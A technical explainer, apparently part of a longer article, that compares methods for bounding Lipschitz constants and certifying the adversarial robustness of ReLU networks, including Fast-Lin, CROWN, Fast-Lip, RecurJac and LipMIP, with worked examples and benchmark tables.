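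These random networks may be a poor guide to trained ones. With ten layers of 20 units, ECLipsE reduced the norm product by a factor of 1.4, whereas SeqLip reduced it by a factor of 7.8 on Scaman and Virmaux's trained network of the same depth and width. One possible reason is that a large random matrix has many singular values close to the largest, so a change can grow almost as much as possible in many directions. Training may make a few directions dominate, and tracking them would then tighten the bound more. Xu and Sivaranjani also tested trained MNIST networks, but these had only three layers, and all the methods gave similar constants.

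A fast method may not give a useful bound either. In the same tests on random networks, LipDiff, which runs on graphics processors, returned constants between 1.7 and 2.6 million times the norm product. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still describes methods based on LipSDP as much less scalable than multiplying norms.

### Why the loss is larger in ℓ1 and ℓ∞

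The factor each layer contributes to the product depends on the choice of norm. Take an n × n matrix of independent normal weights with mean zero and variance 2/n, a common starting point for training ReLU networks. Its ℓ2 operator norm, the largest singular value, is close to 2√2 ≈ 2.83 at any large width. Its ℓ∞ operator norm is the largest sum of absolute weights in a row. The average absolute weight is 2/√(πn), so the absolute weights in a row sum to about 1.13√n, and the norm is at least about 36 for 1,024 units. The same estimate holds for the ℓ1 operator norm, which uses columns instead of rows.

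Each extra layer therefore multiplies the ℓ2 product by about 2.83 and the ℓ1 or ℓ∞ product by 36 or more. The ratios between the true Lipschitz constants can't keep growing with depth like this. For a 784-pixel image, the ℓ∞ constant of a margin is at most √784 = 28 times its ℓ2 constant, however many layers the network has.

Weng and colleagues computed bounds for MNIST networks with 1,024 units per layer. The average ℓ1 bound fell by a factor of 32 from two layers to three, close to the 36 that random weights would give, but by a factor of only 6 from three layers to four. This is only a rough check, because the margins and the strength of weight decay also changed between the networks.

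Comparing the ℓ1 and ℓ2 bounds for the same network removes the effect of the margins and most of the effect of the overall size of the weights. The ℓ2 bound was 1.1 times the ℓ1 bound with two layers, 9 times with three and 97 times with four. Each added layer multiplied this ratio by 8 to 11. For random weights we would expect a factor of about 36/2.83 ≈ 13.

This is good evidence that width makes the ℓ1 product looser at every layer. It doesn't prove that trained weights behave like random ones, because any matrix whose weights are spread fairly evenly over its rows and columns would give a similar pattern. It also doesn't show how far either bound is from the all-patterns constant, because it only compares the two bounds with each other.

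Pintore and Després derived a tighter bound for the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms that needs only matrix multiplication. They replace every weight by its absolute value, multiply the matrices, and take the operator norm of the result. On the small network this gives 3 in ℓ1 and 6 in ℓ∞, which equal the all-patterns constants, while the products of norms are 9 and 12. The method does not reliably improve on the product of norms in ℓ2, because taking absolute values can increase a matrix's ℓ2 norm.

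This bound improves on the product when the large row sums in one layer don't feed the large weights in the next. It helps little with wide random matrices because their row sums are nearly equal. At a width of 1,024, almost all of them are between 33 and 39. The bound also takes absolute values, so it doesn't account for cancellation between positive and negative weights. Pintore and Després proposed a second bound that is always at least as tight as Combettes and Pesquet's in these two norms, and it was exact on a test network whose Lipschitz constant they knew.

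Wang and colleagues adapted the semidefinite approach to ℓ∞. Their tool, GeoLIP, measures the size of an input change by its largest coordinate instead of its Euclidean length. They compared GeoLIP with the norm product on networks trained on MNIST, and also computed the gradient at 200,000 random inputs to find a lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant.

| Network | Norm product | GeoLIP | Steepest sampled slope |
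|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 16 hidden units | 579 | 185 | 175 |
| 2 layers, 256 hidden units | 2,697 | 425 | 307 |
| 8 layers, 64 units per hidden layer | 82,370,000 | 8,327 | 1,131 |

The smallest network has only 65,536 activation patterns, so Wang and colleagues could try them all. The steepest pattern had a slope of 175, the same as the steepest sampled slope. The global constant therefore equals the all-patterns constant for this network, and the entire difference between 175 and 579 comes from multiplying the norms.

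For the eight-layer network, the norm product is at least 9,900 times the all-patterns constant. Part of this factor comes from using ℓ∞ operator norms at every layer. Converting the ℓ2 product greatly tightened the ℓ∞ bound for Weng and colleagues' four-layer network, although Wang and colleagues consider bounds converted from one norm to another too loose to be useful. They don't give the ℓ2 product for their eight-layer network, so we can't tell how much a conversion would have tightened the bound there.

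GeoLIP's constant for that network is 7.4 times the steepest sampled slope. Some of this gap may come from GeoLIP overestimating the all-patterns constant, and some from steeper slopes at inputs that were not sampled. The rest would come from activation patterns that no input can produce.

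## What is lost by ignoring which ReLUs are active

The operator-norm bound uses only the fact that the ReLU never moves two numbers further apart. The identity function and the absolute value have the same property, so replacing every ReLU with either one changes what the network computes but not the product of norms. *RecurJac* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2018) describes the product rule as multiplying the norms of the weight matrices by the steepest slope of each activation function, and that slope is 1 for all three functions.

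A network with one input and two hidden units shows how much this can cost. Let φ be the activation function and

g = φ(x) − φ(x − 4).

The first weight matrix is a column of two ones and the second is the row (1, −1). Each has an ℓ2 norm of √2, so the product of the norms is 2. With the identity, g equals 4 everywhere and its Lipschitz constant is 0. With the ReLU, g rises with slope 1 between 0 and 4 and is flat elsewhere, so the constant is 1. With the absolute value, g rises with slope 2 between 0 and 4, so the constant is 2. The product is exact for the absolute value but twice the true constant for the ReLU. A formula that uses only the weight matrices and the non-expansion property can't give less than 2, because it must also hold for the absolute value.

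SeqLip and LipSDP use a little more information, namely that the slope of a ReLU lies between 0 and 1. But they ignore the biases, which help determine which units are active at a given input. In the small network with margin g = ReLU(3x₁ − 6) + 3 ReLU(x₂ + 2) − 3, the first unit switches on at x₁ = 2. If its bias were −600 instead of −6, it would switch on at x₁ = 200, but both methods would still return 4.24.

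Without the biases, a method has to allow for activation patterns that never occur. For example, in g = ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(−x − 1), the first unit is on only when x > 1 and the second only when x < −1, so they are never on together. The slope of g never exceeds 1, but the all-patterns constant is 2. When a network has few inputs, most patterns are impossible. Twenty ReLUs with two inputs divide the plane with 20 lines into at most 211 regions, so at most 211 of their 1,048,576 patterns occur. The first layers of Scaman and Virmaux's trained networks also had too few inputs for most patterns to occur, which may help explain why SeqLip's constant was up to 144 times the steepest slope they found. With 784 inputs and 20 units, every first-layer pattern normally occurs at some input, though not necessarily at an image with pixel values between 0 and 1.

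A global constant also covers activation patterns that occur only far from the input. In the small network, the first unit stays off within distance 2 of (0, 0). Leaving it out reduces the constant from 4.24 to 3 and raises the certified distance from 0.71 to 1, the true minimum distortion.

### Always on, always off or undecided

To use this information, we need to know which units can switch inside a ball of radius ε around the input. Suppose a unit in the first layer receives z = w·x + b before its ReLU. By Hölder's inequality, moving the input by at most ε changes z by at most ε‖w‖_q, so z stays between

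l = z − ε‖w‖_q and u = z + ε‖w‖_q.

Weng and colleagues sort the units by these limits. A unit is on throughout the ball if l is at least 0, off throughout if u is at most 0, and undecided if l is negative and u is positive. In the small network, an ℓ2 ball of radius 1 around (0, 0) gives the first unit the range −9 to −3 and the second the range 1 to 3, so the first stays off and the second stays on. At radius 2.5, the ranges are −13.5 to 1.5 and −0.5 to 4.5, so both units are undecided.

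In a wide network, the share of undecided units can grow quickly with the radius. A rough estimate assumes first-layer units with random normal weights and no biases, and an MNIST image of typical Euclidean length (about 9). About a fifth of the units are then undecided if each of the 784 pixels may change by one 8-bit step, and about 96% if each may change by eight steps. Trained weights are not random, so the real shares may differ considerably, but the estimate explains why these methods work best in small balls.

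Units in deeper layers are harder to sort. Their inputs are the outputs of earlier ReLUs, and the set of values those outputs can take together has a complicated shape. Weng and colleagues therefore compute a range for each deeper unit that is guaranteed to contain all its possible values but may be too wide. They may then label a unit undecided even though it can't switch, which makes the bound looser but still valid.

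### Fast-Lin

Fast-Lin is the stronger of the two certification methods in *Towards Fast Computation*, and it also supplies the ranges for the deeper units. A ReLU that is always on or always off is already a linear function inside the ball. For an undecided ReLU, Fast-Lin uses two parallel lines, one below it and one above:

u/(u − l) · z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l).

The upper line meets the ReLU at both ends of the range, and the lower line passes through the origin with the same slope. For the range −1 to 3, the slope is 3/4, so the upper line is 0.75(z + 1) and the lower line is 0.75z.

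To bound the margin from below, Fast-Lin replaces each undecided ReLU in the last hidden layer with one of its lines. It uses the lower line if the unit's output raises the margin and the upper line if it lowers the margin. This gives a lower bound on the margin that is linear in the previous layer's outputs. Repeating the replacement in each earlier layer gives a linear function of the perturbed input x′, a·x′ + c, which lies below the margin everywhere in the ball around x. The smallest value of this function in the ball is a·x + c − ε‖a‖_q. If that is positive, no change of size up to ε can switch the decision to the rival class.

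Fast-Lin computes the ranges l and u with the same calculation, treating each hidden unit in turn as the output, starting from the first layer. The ranges depend on ε, so Fast-Lin uses binary search to look for the largest ε it can certify.

We can follow the steps on the one-input network with h₁ = ReLU(x + 1), h₂ = ReLU(x − 1) and g = 5 − h₁ − 9h₂. At x = 0 the true distance is 1.3, and the steepest slope in the ball certifies only 1. For ε = 1.2, the first unit ranges from −0.2 to 2.2 and the second from −2.2 to 0.2. Both lower the margin, so both get their upper lines, 0.917(x + 1.2) and 0.083(x + 1.2). Therefore

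g ≥ 5 − (0.917 + 9 × 0.083)(x + 1.2) ≈ 5 − 1.67(x + 1.2).

The right-hand side is smallest in the ball at x = 1.2, where it equals 1. Since this is positive, Fast-Lin certifies a radius of 1.2, and the binary search continues up to 1.3, the exact answer.

Fast-Lin is exact here because both upper lines meet their ReLUs at the input where the margin is smallest. Usually some of the lines differ from their ReLUs at that input. For the range −1 to 1, the lower line gives −0.5 at z = −1, where the ReLU gives 0. Errors like this widen the ranges in the next layer, so more units could be either active or inactive, and their upper and lower lines are further apart. The bound therefore tends to get looser with depth.

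Weng and colleagues chose parallel lines for speed, because the upper and lower bounds can then share one set of matrix products. They found that *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples* derives the same layer-by-layer procedure from the dual of a linear program.

CROWN, introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, keeps Fast-Lin's upper line but adapts the lower one to each unit. Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 stays at or below the ReLU. CROWN uses slope 0 if the range extends further below zero than above it, and slope 1 otherwise. For the range −3 to 1, Fast-Lin's lower line has slope 1/4, and the area between it and the ReLU is 1.5. CROWN's flat line reduces that area to 0.5. The smaller area makes a tighter bound likely but doesn't guarantee one, because the flat line is further from the ReLU wherever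 z is positive.

### Fast-Lip

Fast-Lip, Weng and colleagues' other method, uses Fast-Lin's three classes of unit to compute an upper limit on the gradient norm in the ball. It then divides the margin by that limit, as the Lipschitz bounds do, so it is a direct improvement on them.

For a network with one hidden layer, the gradient component for pixel k is a sum over the hidden units. Each unit that is on contributes its output weight times its input weight for that pixel. Units that are always on contribute a fixed total, and units that are always off contribute nothing. Among the units that could be either on or off, the component is largest when those with positive contributions are on and the others are off, and smallest when the reverse is true. Fast-Lip keeps whichever of these two values has the larger absolute value, repeats this for every pixel, and takes the dual norm of the resulting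 vector.

With more layers, the slopes of earlier units are uncertain too, so ranges replace the weights leading into a unit. Fast-Lip carries these ranges one layer at a time. In practice it starts from the output, because a margin is a single number, while an image has hundreds or thousands of them.

Fast-Lip can be loose because it bounds each component of the gradient separately, so the bounds for different pixels can come from different activation patterns. For example, the network with h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and g = 2h₁ − h₂ has a margin of 5 at the input (2, 1). In a ball of radius 1.4 around this input, the first unit is always on and the second can be on or off. The gradient is (1, 3) if the second unit is on and (2, 2) if it is off. Fast-Lip takes the larger value of each component and gets (2, 3), a gradient that no pattern produces. Its length is √13, so Fast-Lip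 certifies a distance of 5/√13 ≈ 1.39. The product of operator norms is √10, which gives the true distance, 5/√10 ≈ 1.58. Fast-Lip does worse than the operator-norm bound here even though it uses more information about the network.

### RecurJac

Zhang and colleagues' method, RecurJac, reduces the looseness that ranges introduce in deeper networks. Suppose the slope of the margin is 2 + λ with respect to one first-layer unit and 2 − λ with respect to another, where λ is the unknown slope, 0 or 1, of a second-layer unit. If both first-layer units are on and the input feeds each of them with weight 1, the total slope is (2 + λ) + (2 − λ) = 4 whatever λ is. Fast-Lip first converts the two expressions to the ranges 2 to 3 and 1 to 2, which discards the fact that both contain the same λ, and then adds the ranges to get 3 to 5.

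RecurJac avoids the conversion whenever it can determine the sign of such an expression throughout the ball. The sign shows whether an undecided unit in the layer below should be on or off to maximize the gradient component. RecurJac can then fix that unit's slope and merge the weight matrices on either side of it, which leaves the same problem for a network with one layer fewer. It then repeats the step on the shorter network. When it can't determine the sign, it uses ranges, as Fast-Lip does.

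On ordinarily trained MNIST networks with 1,024 units per layer, RecurJac raised the average certified ℓ∞ distance for a random target class from Fast-Lip's 0.0237 to 0.0287 with three layers, and from 0.0188 to 0.0240 with four. Zhang and colleagues also tested networks trained on attacked images (adversarial training), where RecurJac raised the distance from 0.118 to 0.138 with three layers and from 0.053 to 0.086 with four. The gain was larger with four layers in both cases, at 27% for ordinary training and 63% for adversarial training.

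For a network with L layers, the recursion takes at most L times as long as Fast-Lip. Computing one local Lipschitz constant for a ten-layer CIFAR-10 network took about 10 seconds on a single processor core. Versions that worked forwards from the input sometimes gave slightly tighter bounds, but took an hour or more.

Known signs may become rarer in deep networks. Zhang and colleagues measured how far an image of the digit 1 could move while RecurJac still guaranteed the sign of at least one component of the gradient. The networks had 20 units per hidden layer and leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative values by 0.3 instead of replacing them with zero. For the two-layer network the distance was infinite, because at least one component kept its sign for every possible input. The distance then fell steadily as the depth rose to ten layers. The experiment concerns the gradient of the whole network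 rather than the partial slopes used in the recursion, so it is only indirect evidence of how well the recursion works in deep networks.

### How much of the gap these methods recover

On the toy MNIST networks with 20 units per layer, Weng and colleagues could compare their bounds with the exact ℓ∞ distortion. The exact distortion was 2.5 times the Fast-Lin bound for the two-layer network and 3.0 times for the three-layer network. For Fast-Lip, the factors were 2.9 and 4.8.

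In the ℓ∞ norm, better lines could not have recovered much more. Weng and colleagues also solved linear programs that allow each undecided ReLU's output to lie anywhere in the triangle between the ReLU and its upper line. This is the tightest convex description of a single ReLU, but it still left gaps of factors of 2.4 and 2.8. The remaining gap comes mainly from describing each undecided unit separately, even though a single input determines them all. The gain was larger in the ℓ2 norm, where the best linear program certified distances about 50% larger than Fast-Lin's on both toy networks.

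For the six larger networks, the smallest distortion found by an attack takes the place of the exact value:

| Norm | Network | Fast-Lin | Fast-Lip | Attack ÷ Fast-Lin | Attack ÷ Fast-Lip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | MNIST, 2 layers | 0.03083 | 0.02512 | 4.2 | 5.1 |
| ℓ∞ | MNIST, 3 layers | 0.02216 | 0.01236 | 6.7 | 12 |
| ℓ∞ | MNIST, 4 layers | 0.00823 | 0.00264 | 16 | 49 |
| ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10, 5 layers | 0.00170 | 0.00030 | 14 | 78 |
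| ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10, 6 layers | 0.00090 | 0.00007 | 21 | about 270 |
| ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10, 7 layers | 0.00134 | 0.00008 | 16 | about 270 |
| ℓ2 | MNIST, 2 layers | 0.63299 | 0.59033 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| ℓ2 | MNIST, 3 layers | 0.43892 | 0.26980 | 4.6 | 7.6 |
| ℓ2 | MNIST, 4 layers | 0.18891 | 0.06487 | 10 | 29 |
| ℓ2 | CIFAR-10, 5 layers | 0.07654 | 0.01417 | 12 | 67 |
| ℓ2 | CIFAR-10, 6 layers | 0.04129 | 0.00331 | 18 | 231 |
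| ℓ2 | CIFAR-10, 7 layers | 0.05938 | 0.00407 | 16 | 239 |

On the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, the ℓ2 operator-norm bound was 3,400 times smaller than the distortion found by the attack, while the Fast-Lin bound is 16 times smaller. But in the ℓ∞ norm, all three Fast-Lin bounds for CIFAR-10 are less than half of one 8-bit step, so they cover no 8-bit image other than the original. On the MNIST networks, the average Fast-Lin bound guarantees that the prediction survives a change of up to seven steps in every pixel with two layers, and up to two steps with four layers.

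Fast-Lip deteriorates much faster with depth. Zhang and colleagues consider its bounds useful only for networks with fewer than four layers, and the table broadly supports this.

In the ℓ1 norm, Fast-Lip certified a larger distortion on the two-layer MNIST network (5.10) than Fast-Lin (3.88) or the linear program (4.47). This is because the dual of ℓ1 is ℓ∞, so the Lipschitz constant is the largest component of the gradient, and it doesn't matter that the bounds on different components use different activation patterns. With one hidden layer, some choice for the undecided units produces that largest component. On the deeper networks, the ranges carried between layers become too wide, and Fast-Lin was better in ℓ1 as well. Its ℓ1 bound on the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network was about 26 times smaller than the distortion the attack found.

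We can't credit the whole improvement to knowing which ReLUs are active. Both methods multiply the weight matrices together before taking a norm, so they also recover some of what the operator-norm bound loses by multiplying the norms of separate layers. The choice of norm matters too. On the four-layer MNIST network, Fast-Lin's ℓ∞ bound is about 800 times the operator-norm bound computed directly in ℓ∞, but only 1.3 times the bound of 0.0063 we get by converting the ℓ2 operator-norm bound to ℓ∞.

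RecurJac gives a cleaner comparison, because the same algorithm can compute a local or a global constant. Zhang and colleagues picked one image for each dataset and increased the radius of an ℓ∞ ball around it. As more units became undecided, the Lipschitz constant rose until it levelled off at a global constant, the value for the worst pattern the method allows. Even this was orders of magnitude below the product of norms. The difference between the constants at small and large radii comes from knowing which units can switch. The experiment used too few images to show how steeply the constant rises for others.

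Fast-Lin took between about 0.1 seconds and one minute per image on a single processor core. The linear programs took from 21 seconds to 12 minutes on the two- and three-layer MNIST networks and were infeasible for networks with more than 4,000 neurons.

The bounds also depend on how the network was trained. After adversarial training against ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3, Fast-Lin's average bound for a random target class rose from 0.022 to 0.173 on a three-layer MNIST network, and from 0.008 to 0.112 on a four-layer one. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened class probabilities of a first, raised it only to 0.038 and 0.020, respectively. We can't tell from the bounds alone whether adversarial training increased the minimum distortion, tightened the bound, or both.

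### Why the operator-norm bound sometimes wins in ℓ2

The ℓ2 operator-norm bound was better than Fast-Lip on two of the six larger networks. It certified 0.177 against Fast-Lip's 0.065 on the four-layer MNIST network, and 0.0108 against 0.0033 on the six-layer CIFAR-10 network. This seems odd because Fast-Lip uses the biases, the input and the radius, and the operator-norm bound uses none of them.

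The example at (2, 1) shows how this can happen. Fast-Lip chooses the worst pattern separately for each pixel, so it ignores the cancellation between positive and negative weights that the largest singular value takes into account. This loosens the bound slightly if few units are undecided, but greatly if most are. In a network with random normal weights, 784 pixels and 1,024 hidden units, all undecided, about half of the units make a positive contribution for each pixel, and Fast-Lip treats exactly those as active. The resulting ℓ2 constant is about five times the product of the two operator norms. The looseness can compound with more layers.

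In the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms, Fast-Lip's constant never exceeds the norm product, and in the measurements it gave the better bound every time. Each of Fast-Lip's gradient components is at most a sum over all paths from that pixel to the margin, where each path contributes the absolute value of the product of its weights. The total of these sums over all pixels is at most the product of the ℓ∞ operator norms, and the largest of them is at most the product of the ℓ1 operator norms. No such inequality holds in ℓ2, because replacing weights with their absolute values can increase a matrix's largest singular value. For a random 1,024 × 1,024 matrix, it becomes about 13 times as large.

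The operator-norm bound was tighter than Fast-Lip on the two networks where its looseness had fallen despite an extra layer. Some property of those weight matrices, possibly due to stronger weight decay, helped the operator-norm bound more than Fast-Lip. Both bounds are valid, so a user can compute both and keep the larger. Fast-Lin was better than either on all six networks, though only barely on the four-layer MNIST network.

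### Dropping inactive units from the norm product

A simpler correction is possible for AlexNet and VGG-16. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* keeps the product of layer norms, but before computing each norm it deletes the matrix columns that read from units known to be off and the rows that feed units that can't switch on.

The method also reduces the weight of some units that might switch on. Suppose a unit's pre-activation is −6 at the original input and can reach at most 3 inside the ball. Its output can then rise from 0 to 3 while its pre-activation rises by 9, so its slope measured from the original input is at most 1/3. Multiplying that unit's row by 1/3 instead of 1 still gives a valid bound. The resulting constant limits the change between the original input and any other point in the ball, rather than between any two points in the ball. This is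 enough to certify a distance because an attack always starts from the original input.

The calculation runs through the network once, computing the reduced norm L at each layer and multiplying the running product by it. It also multiplies the radius by L, since L limits how far that layer's outputs can move. If every value in a max-pooling window is known to be zero, the output is too, so the method can carry the deletions past pooling layers.

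In the small network at (0, 0), the first unit is inactive, so the first layer's norm falls from 3 to 1. The algorithm as stated in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* uses the full norm of the final layer, √10, so it certifies 3/√10 ≈ 0.95, while the ordinary product certifies 0.32. The result would be exact if the algorithm also dropped the final layer's weight on the inactive unit.

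On several networks, the local bounds on the Lipschitz constant were tighter than the global ones, and they can be computed efficiently enough for AlexNet and VGG-16. But the method still multiplies the layers' norms, so the bound doesn't get tighter when the layers are misaligned. The method also multiplies the ball's radius by each layer's norm, so the radius grows quickly. After five layers with norms of 3, the ball is 243 times as wide as at the input, and the method may count far more units in the later layers as able to switch on. The deletions therefore help most in the early layers and for very small balls.

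### What no fast method can guarantee

Weng and colleagues' hardness theorem for the ℓ1 norm applies to all fast methods of this kind. Unless P = NP, none of them can guarantee an approximation factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n, where n is the number of neurons and o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero as n grows.

The proof uses the set-cover problem, in which the task is to choose the fewest sets from a collection that together contain every element. Weng and colleagues turn any such problem into a ReLU network. Each set becomes an input, which is 1 if we choose the set and 0 if we don't. Each element becomes a hidden unit that equals 1 if at least one chosen set contains it. The output is positive only if all of these units equal 1. The smallest ℓ1 change to the all-zero input that makes the output positive is the size of the smallest cover. An algorithm that approximates the distortion well would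 thus approximate the size of the smallest cover well, and earlier work had proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can do so within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n unless P = NP.

This simple version works only for inputs of 0 and 1, because an attacker who can use fractions may cover every element with a smaller total. For example, it takes two of the sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3} to cover all three elements, but half of each set also gives every element a total of 1, and the three halves add up to only 1.5. The proof for real-valued inputs therefore needs an additional hidden unit for each input.

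The theorem doesn't explain why the operator-norm bound is so loose. For all the larger CIFAR-10 networks, ln n is about 9, but the ℓ1 operator-norm bound was more than three million times smaller than the distortion the attack found. This comparison alone isn't conclusive, because the theorem allows for problems that are harder to approximate than a factor of ln n. But Fast-Lin, which also runs in polynomial time, came within a factor of 18 to 26 of the attack on the same networks, so nearly all of the operator-norm bound's looseness there was avoidable.

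Complete verifiers avoid the limit but may take a long time to run. They pick an undecided ReLU and consider two cases, one with the unit on and one with it off. In each case that ReLU is linear, so the bounds on the rest of the network become tighter. If a case is still unresolved, they split on another unit. Because k undecided units can require up to 2ᵏ cases, a verifier facing hundreds of undecided units succeeds only if the bounds settle most cases early.

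α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2025 verification competition, combines this splitting with CROWN's lines. It adjusts the slopes of the lower lines by gradient descent (the α in its name) and uses a second set of adjustable numbers, β, to take account of the splits already made. This makes it much stronger than a single pass of Fast-Lin, although the competition's tasks don't ask for the exact minimum distortion.

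## Why an exact Lipschitz constant can still give a loose bound

SeqLip, LipSDP, Fast-Lip and RecurJac are all meant to estimate the Lipschitz constant more accurately, but even the exact constant can give a loose bound. Dividing the margin by the exact constant gives the true distance to the decision boundary only if the margin falls at the steepest rate all the way from the input to the boundary.

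### Two margins with the same average slope

Consider two networks with a single input x, each with a margin of 1 at x = 0:

g₁ = 1 − 0.1 ReLU(x) − 9.9 ReLU(x − 5),

g₂ = 1 − 10 ReLU(x) + 9.9 ReLU(x − 0.05).

The first margin falls at a rate of 0.1 until it reaches 0.5 at x = 5, then at a rate of 10. The second falls at a rate of 10 until it reaches 0.5 at x = 0.05, then at a rate of 0.1. Both reach zero at x = 5.05, and neither falls when x decreases, so the true minimum distortion is 5.05 for both.

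Both functions have a global Lipschitz constant of 10, which certifies a distance of only 0.1. For g₁, a local constant raises the bound to nearly the true distance. The steepest slope within distance 5 is 0.1, and dividing the margin by this slope gives 10, but the guarantee cannot exceed the radius of 5. For g₂, no choice of radius helps, because every ball around 0 contains points where the slope is 10. The bound stays at 0.1, about 50 times smaller than the true distance, even though the constant is exact.

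The loss comes from a single step in Hein and Andriushchenko's proof. Before that step, they show that any change δ that switches the decision satisfies

‖δ‖_p ≥ g(x) / ∫₀¹ ‖∇g(x + tδ)‖_q dt.

The denominator is the average gradient norm along the straight line from x to x + δ. For both g₁ and g₂ it is 1/5.05 ≈ 0.198, which gives exactly 5.05. But we don't know in advance which line leads to the nearest adversarial example, so the Lipschitz bound uses the largest gradient norm anywhere in a ball instead of the average.

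With more than one input, even the average can be too pessimistic, because the gradient may point away from the path. For example, let g = 1 − x₁ + 10|x₂|, where a network can compute |x₂| as ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(−x₂). The nearest zero to (0, 0) is at (1, 0), a distance of 1. On either side of the path between these points, the gradient is (−1, ±10), with length 10.05, so the formula certifies a distance of only about 0.1. The gradient is this long mainly because the margin rises steeply as x₂ moves away from 0, and a Lipschitz constant includes steep rises as well as steep falls.

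### Integrating the constant over growing balls

Zhang and colleagues use a refinement that recovers part of this loss. Let L(t) be the local Lipschitz constant in the ball of radius t around the input. At distance t the slope is at most L(t), so moving a distance R can lower the margin by at most

∫₀ᴿ L(t) dt.

The decision can't change within distance R if this integral is smaller than the margin. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues divided the radius into 30 equal steps and used the constant at the outer end of each step, which can only overestimate the integral.

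For g₁ the integral is 0.5 at R = 5 and reaches 1 at R = 5.05, so the bound is exact. With 30 steps the certified distance stays at 5, because another step of about 0.17 at slope 10 would use more than the remaining margin. Thirty steps work better on the earlier network g = 5 − ReLU(x + 1) − 9 ReLU(x − 1). The best single ball around 0 certifies a distance of 1 for that network, while the exact integral gives the true distance of 1.3 and 30 steps give 1.29.

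For g₂, the integral doesn't improve the bound. L(t) is 10 at every radius, so the integral is 10R and reaches the margin at R = 0.1. L(t) never falls as the ball grows, because each ball contains all the smaller ones, so a steep stretch next to the input keeps L(t) high at every radius.

Integrating can at most double the distance α that the best single ball certifies. At any radius beyond α, the constant must be at least g(x)/α, since otherwise that radius would have certified more than α. The integral therefore grows at a rate of at least g(x)/α beyond α, and it reaches the margin by 2α. Zhang and colleagues don't report their distances without the integral, so we can't tell how much integrating increased them.

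We could instead bound the slope only at points exactly t away from the input. For g₂ this would give 5.05, but RecurJac couldn't benefit from it on an image. RecurJac uses the range of w·x + b to determine whether a first-layer unit can switch, and with two or more inputs that range is the same on the surface of a ball as in the whole ball.

### Computing the local constant exactly

Jordan and Dimakis's LipMIP computes exact local Lipschitz constants in the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms. It solves a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints and some unknowns that must be whole numbers. The unknowns include the input x and, for each ReLU, a number a that is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. One set of inequalities forces a to match the sign of the unit's input, so the program allows only activation patterns that occur in the chosen region.

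A second set of inequalities reproduces backpropagation, in which a derivative v passes through a unit that is on and becomes 0 at a unit that is off. The result y = av is not linear in the unknowns. But if v lies between known limits l ≤ 0 and u ≥ 0, the inequalities

la ≤ y ≤ ua and v − u(1 − a) ≤ y ≤ v − l(1 − a)

force y to equal v when a = 1 and 0 when a = 0. The solver then maximises the dual norm of the gradient. If it stops early, it still returns a valid upper bound on the constant.

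Jordan and Dimakis used LipMIP to check other methods on two kinds of small network. The first kind distinguished the MNIST digits 1 and 7 and had three hidden layers of 20 units. They computed its Lipschitz constant in ℓ∞ balls of radius 0.1, which took LipMIP 69 seconds on average. The second kind classified synthetic data with ten inputs. They computed its constant over all inputs between 0 and 1, which took 39 seconds on average. The table gives the average ratio of each method's ℓ∞ constant to the exact one.

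| Method | MNIST, small balls | Synthetic data, whole input range |
|---|---|---|
| Steepest of 1,000 random points | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| CLEVER | 0.63 | 1.28 |
| LipMIP | 1 | 1 |
| LipMIP with fractional a | 1.39 | 4.62 |
| Fast-Lip | 1.63 | 4.88 |
| LipSDP-Network | 2.14 | 1.39 |
| SeqLip | 2.20 | 1.99 |
| Norm product | 3.13 | 10.97 |

On MNIST, CLEVER's constant was on average 37% too low, which would make the quotient about 1.6 times larger than the exact constant justifies. Fast-Lip was fairly accurate in the small balls, where it can rule out many activation patterns, but not over the whole input range. LipSDP-Network and SeqLip compared better over the whole range because they ignore the region, but neither gives a guaranteed upper bound in the version Jordan and Dimakis ran.

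LipMIP does not scale far beyond these sizes. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, ran it on small fully connected networks with 16 inputs. With 32 units per hidden layer, it finished in 16 seconds. With 64 and 128 units, it reached the 1,000-second limit, and its upper bounds at that point, 103 and 457, were looser than the norm products of 33 and 49.

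Shi and colleagues' own method bounds the gradient with sloped lines, much as CROWN bounds the network's output, whereas RecurJac uses plain ranges when it can't determine a sign. Shi and colleagues' method can also split undecided ReLUs into separate cases. On the same two networks, it gave constants of 16.3 and 28.7. For a six-layer convolutional network trained on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, it gave a constant of about 25,000, compared with 87 million from the norm product.

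Even that constant gives a very small certified distance. It applies to individual class scores, so in the ℓ∞ norm the constant for the margin between two classes can be twice as large. If the top class's score led by 10 and pixel values ranged from 0 to 1, the certified distance would be about 0.0002, a twentieth of an 8-bit step. No one knows the exact constant for this network, so we can't tell how much a better estimate would tighten the bound.

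### Why the exact constant is hard to compute

Jordan and Dimakis proved their hardness result by turning the independent-set problem into a problem about Lipschitz constants. The independent-set problem is to find the largest set of vertices in a graph such that no two are joined by an edge. Their network has an input and a hidden unit for each vertex. The hidden unit switches on only if its own vertex's input is close to 1 and the inputs of all neighbouring vertices are close to −1, so the units of two joined vertices can never be on together.

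The weights are scaled so that each active unit adds exactly 1 to the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, which makes the ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant equal to the size of the largest independent set. For example, if three vertices are joined in a row, the largest independent set consists of the two end vertices. Their units can be on together, and the gradient is then (½, −1, ½), whose ℓ1 norm is 2.

The independent-set problem is extremely hard to approximate, and so, as a result, is the network's Lipschitz constant. The proof assumes that 3SAT, a standard problem in logic, can't be solved in less than exponential time (the exponential time hypothesis). Under this assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation ratio of d^(1−c) for any constant c > 0, where d measures the size of the network's description.

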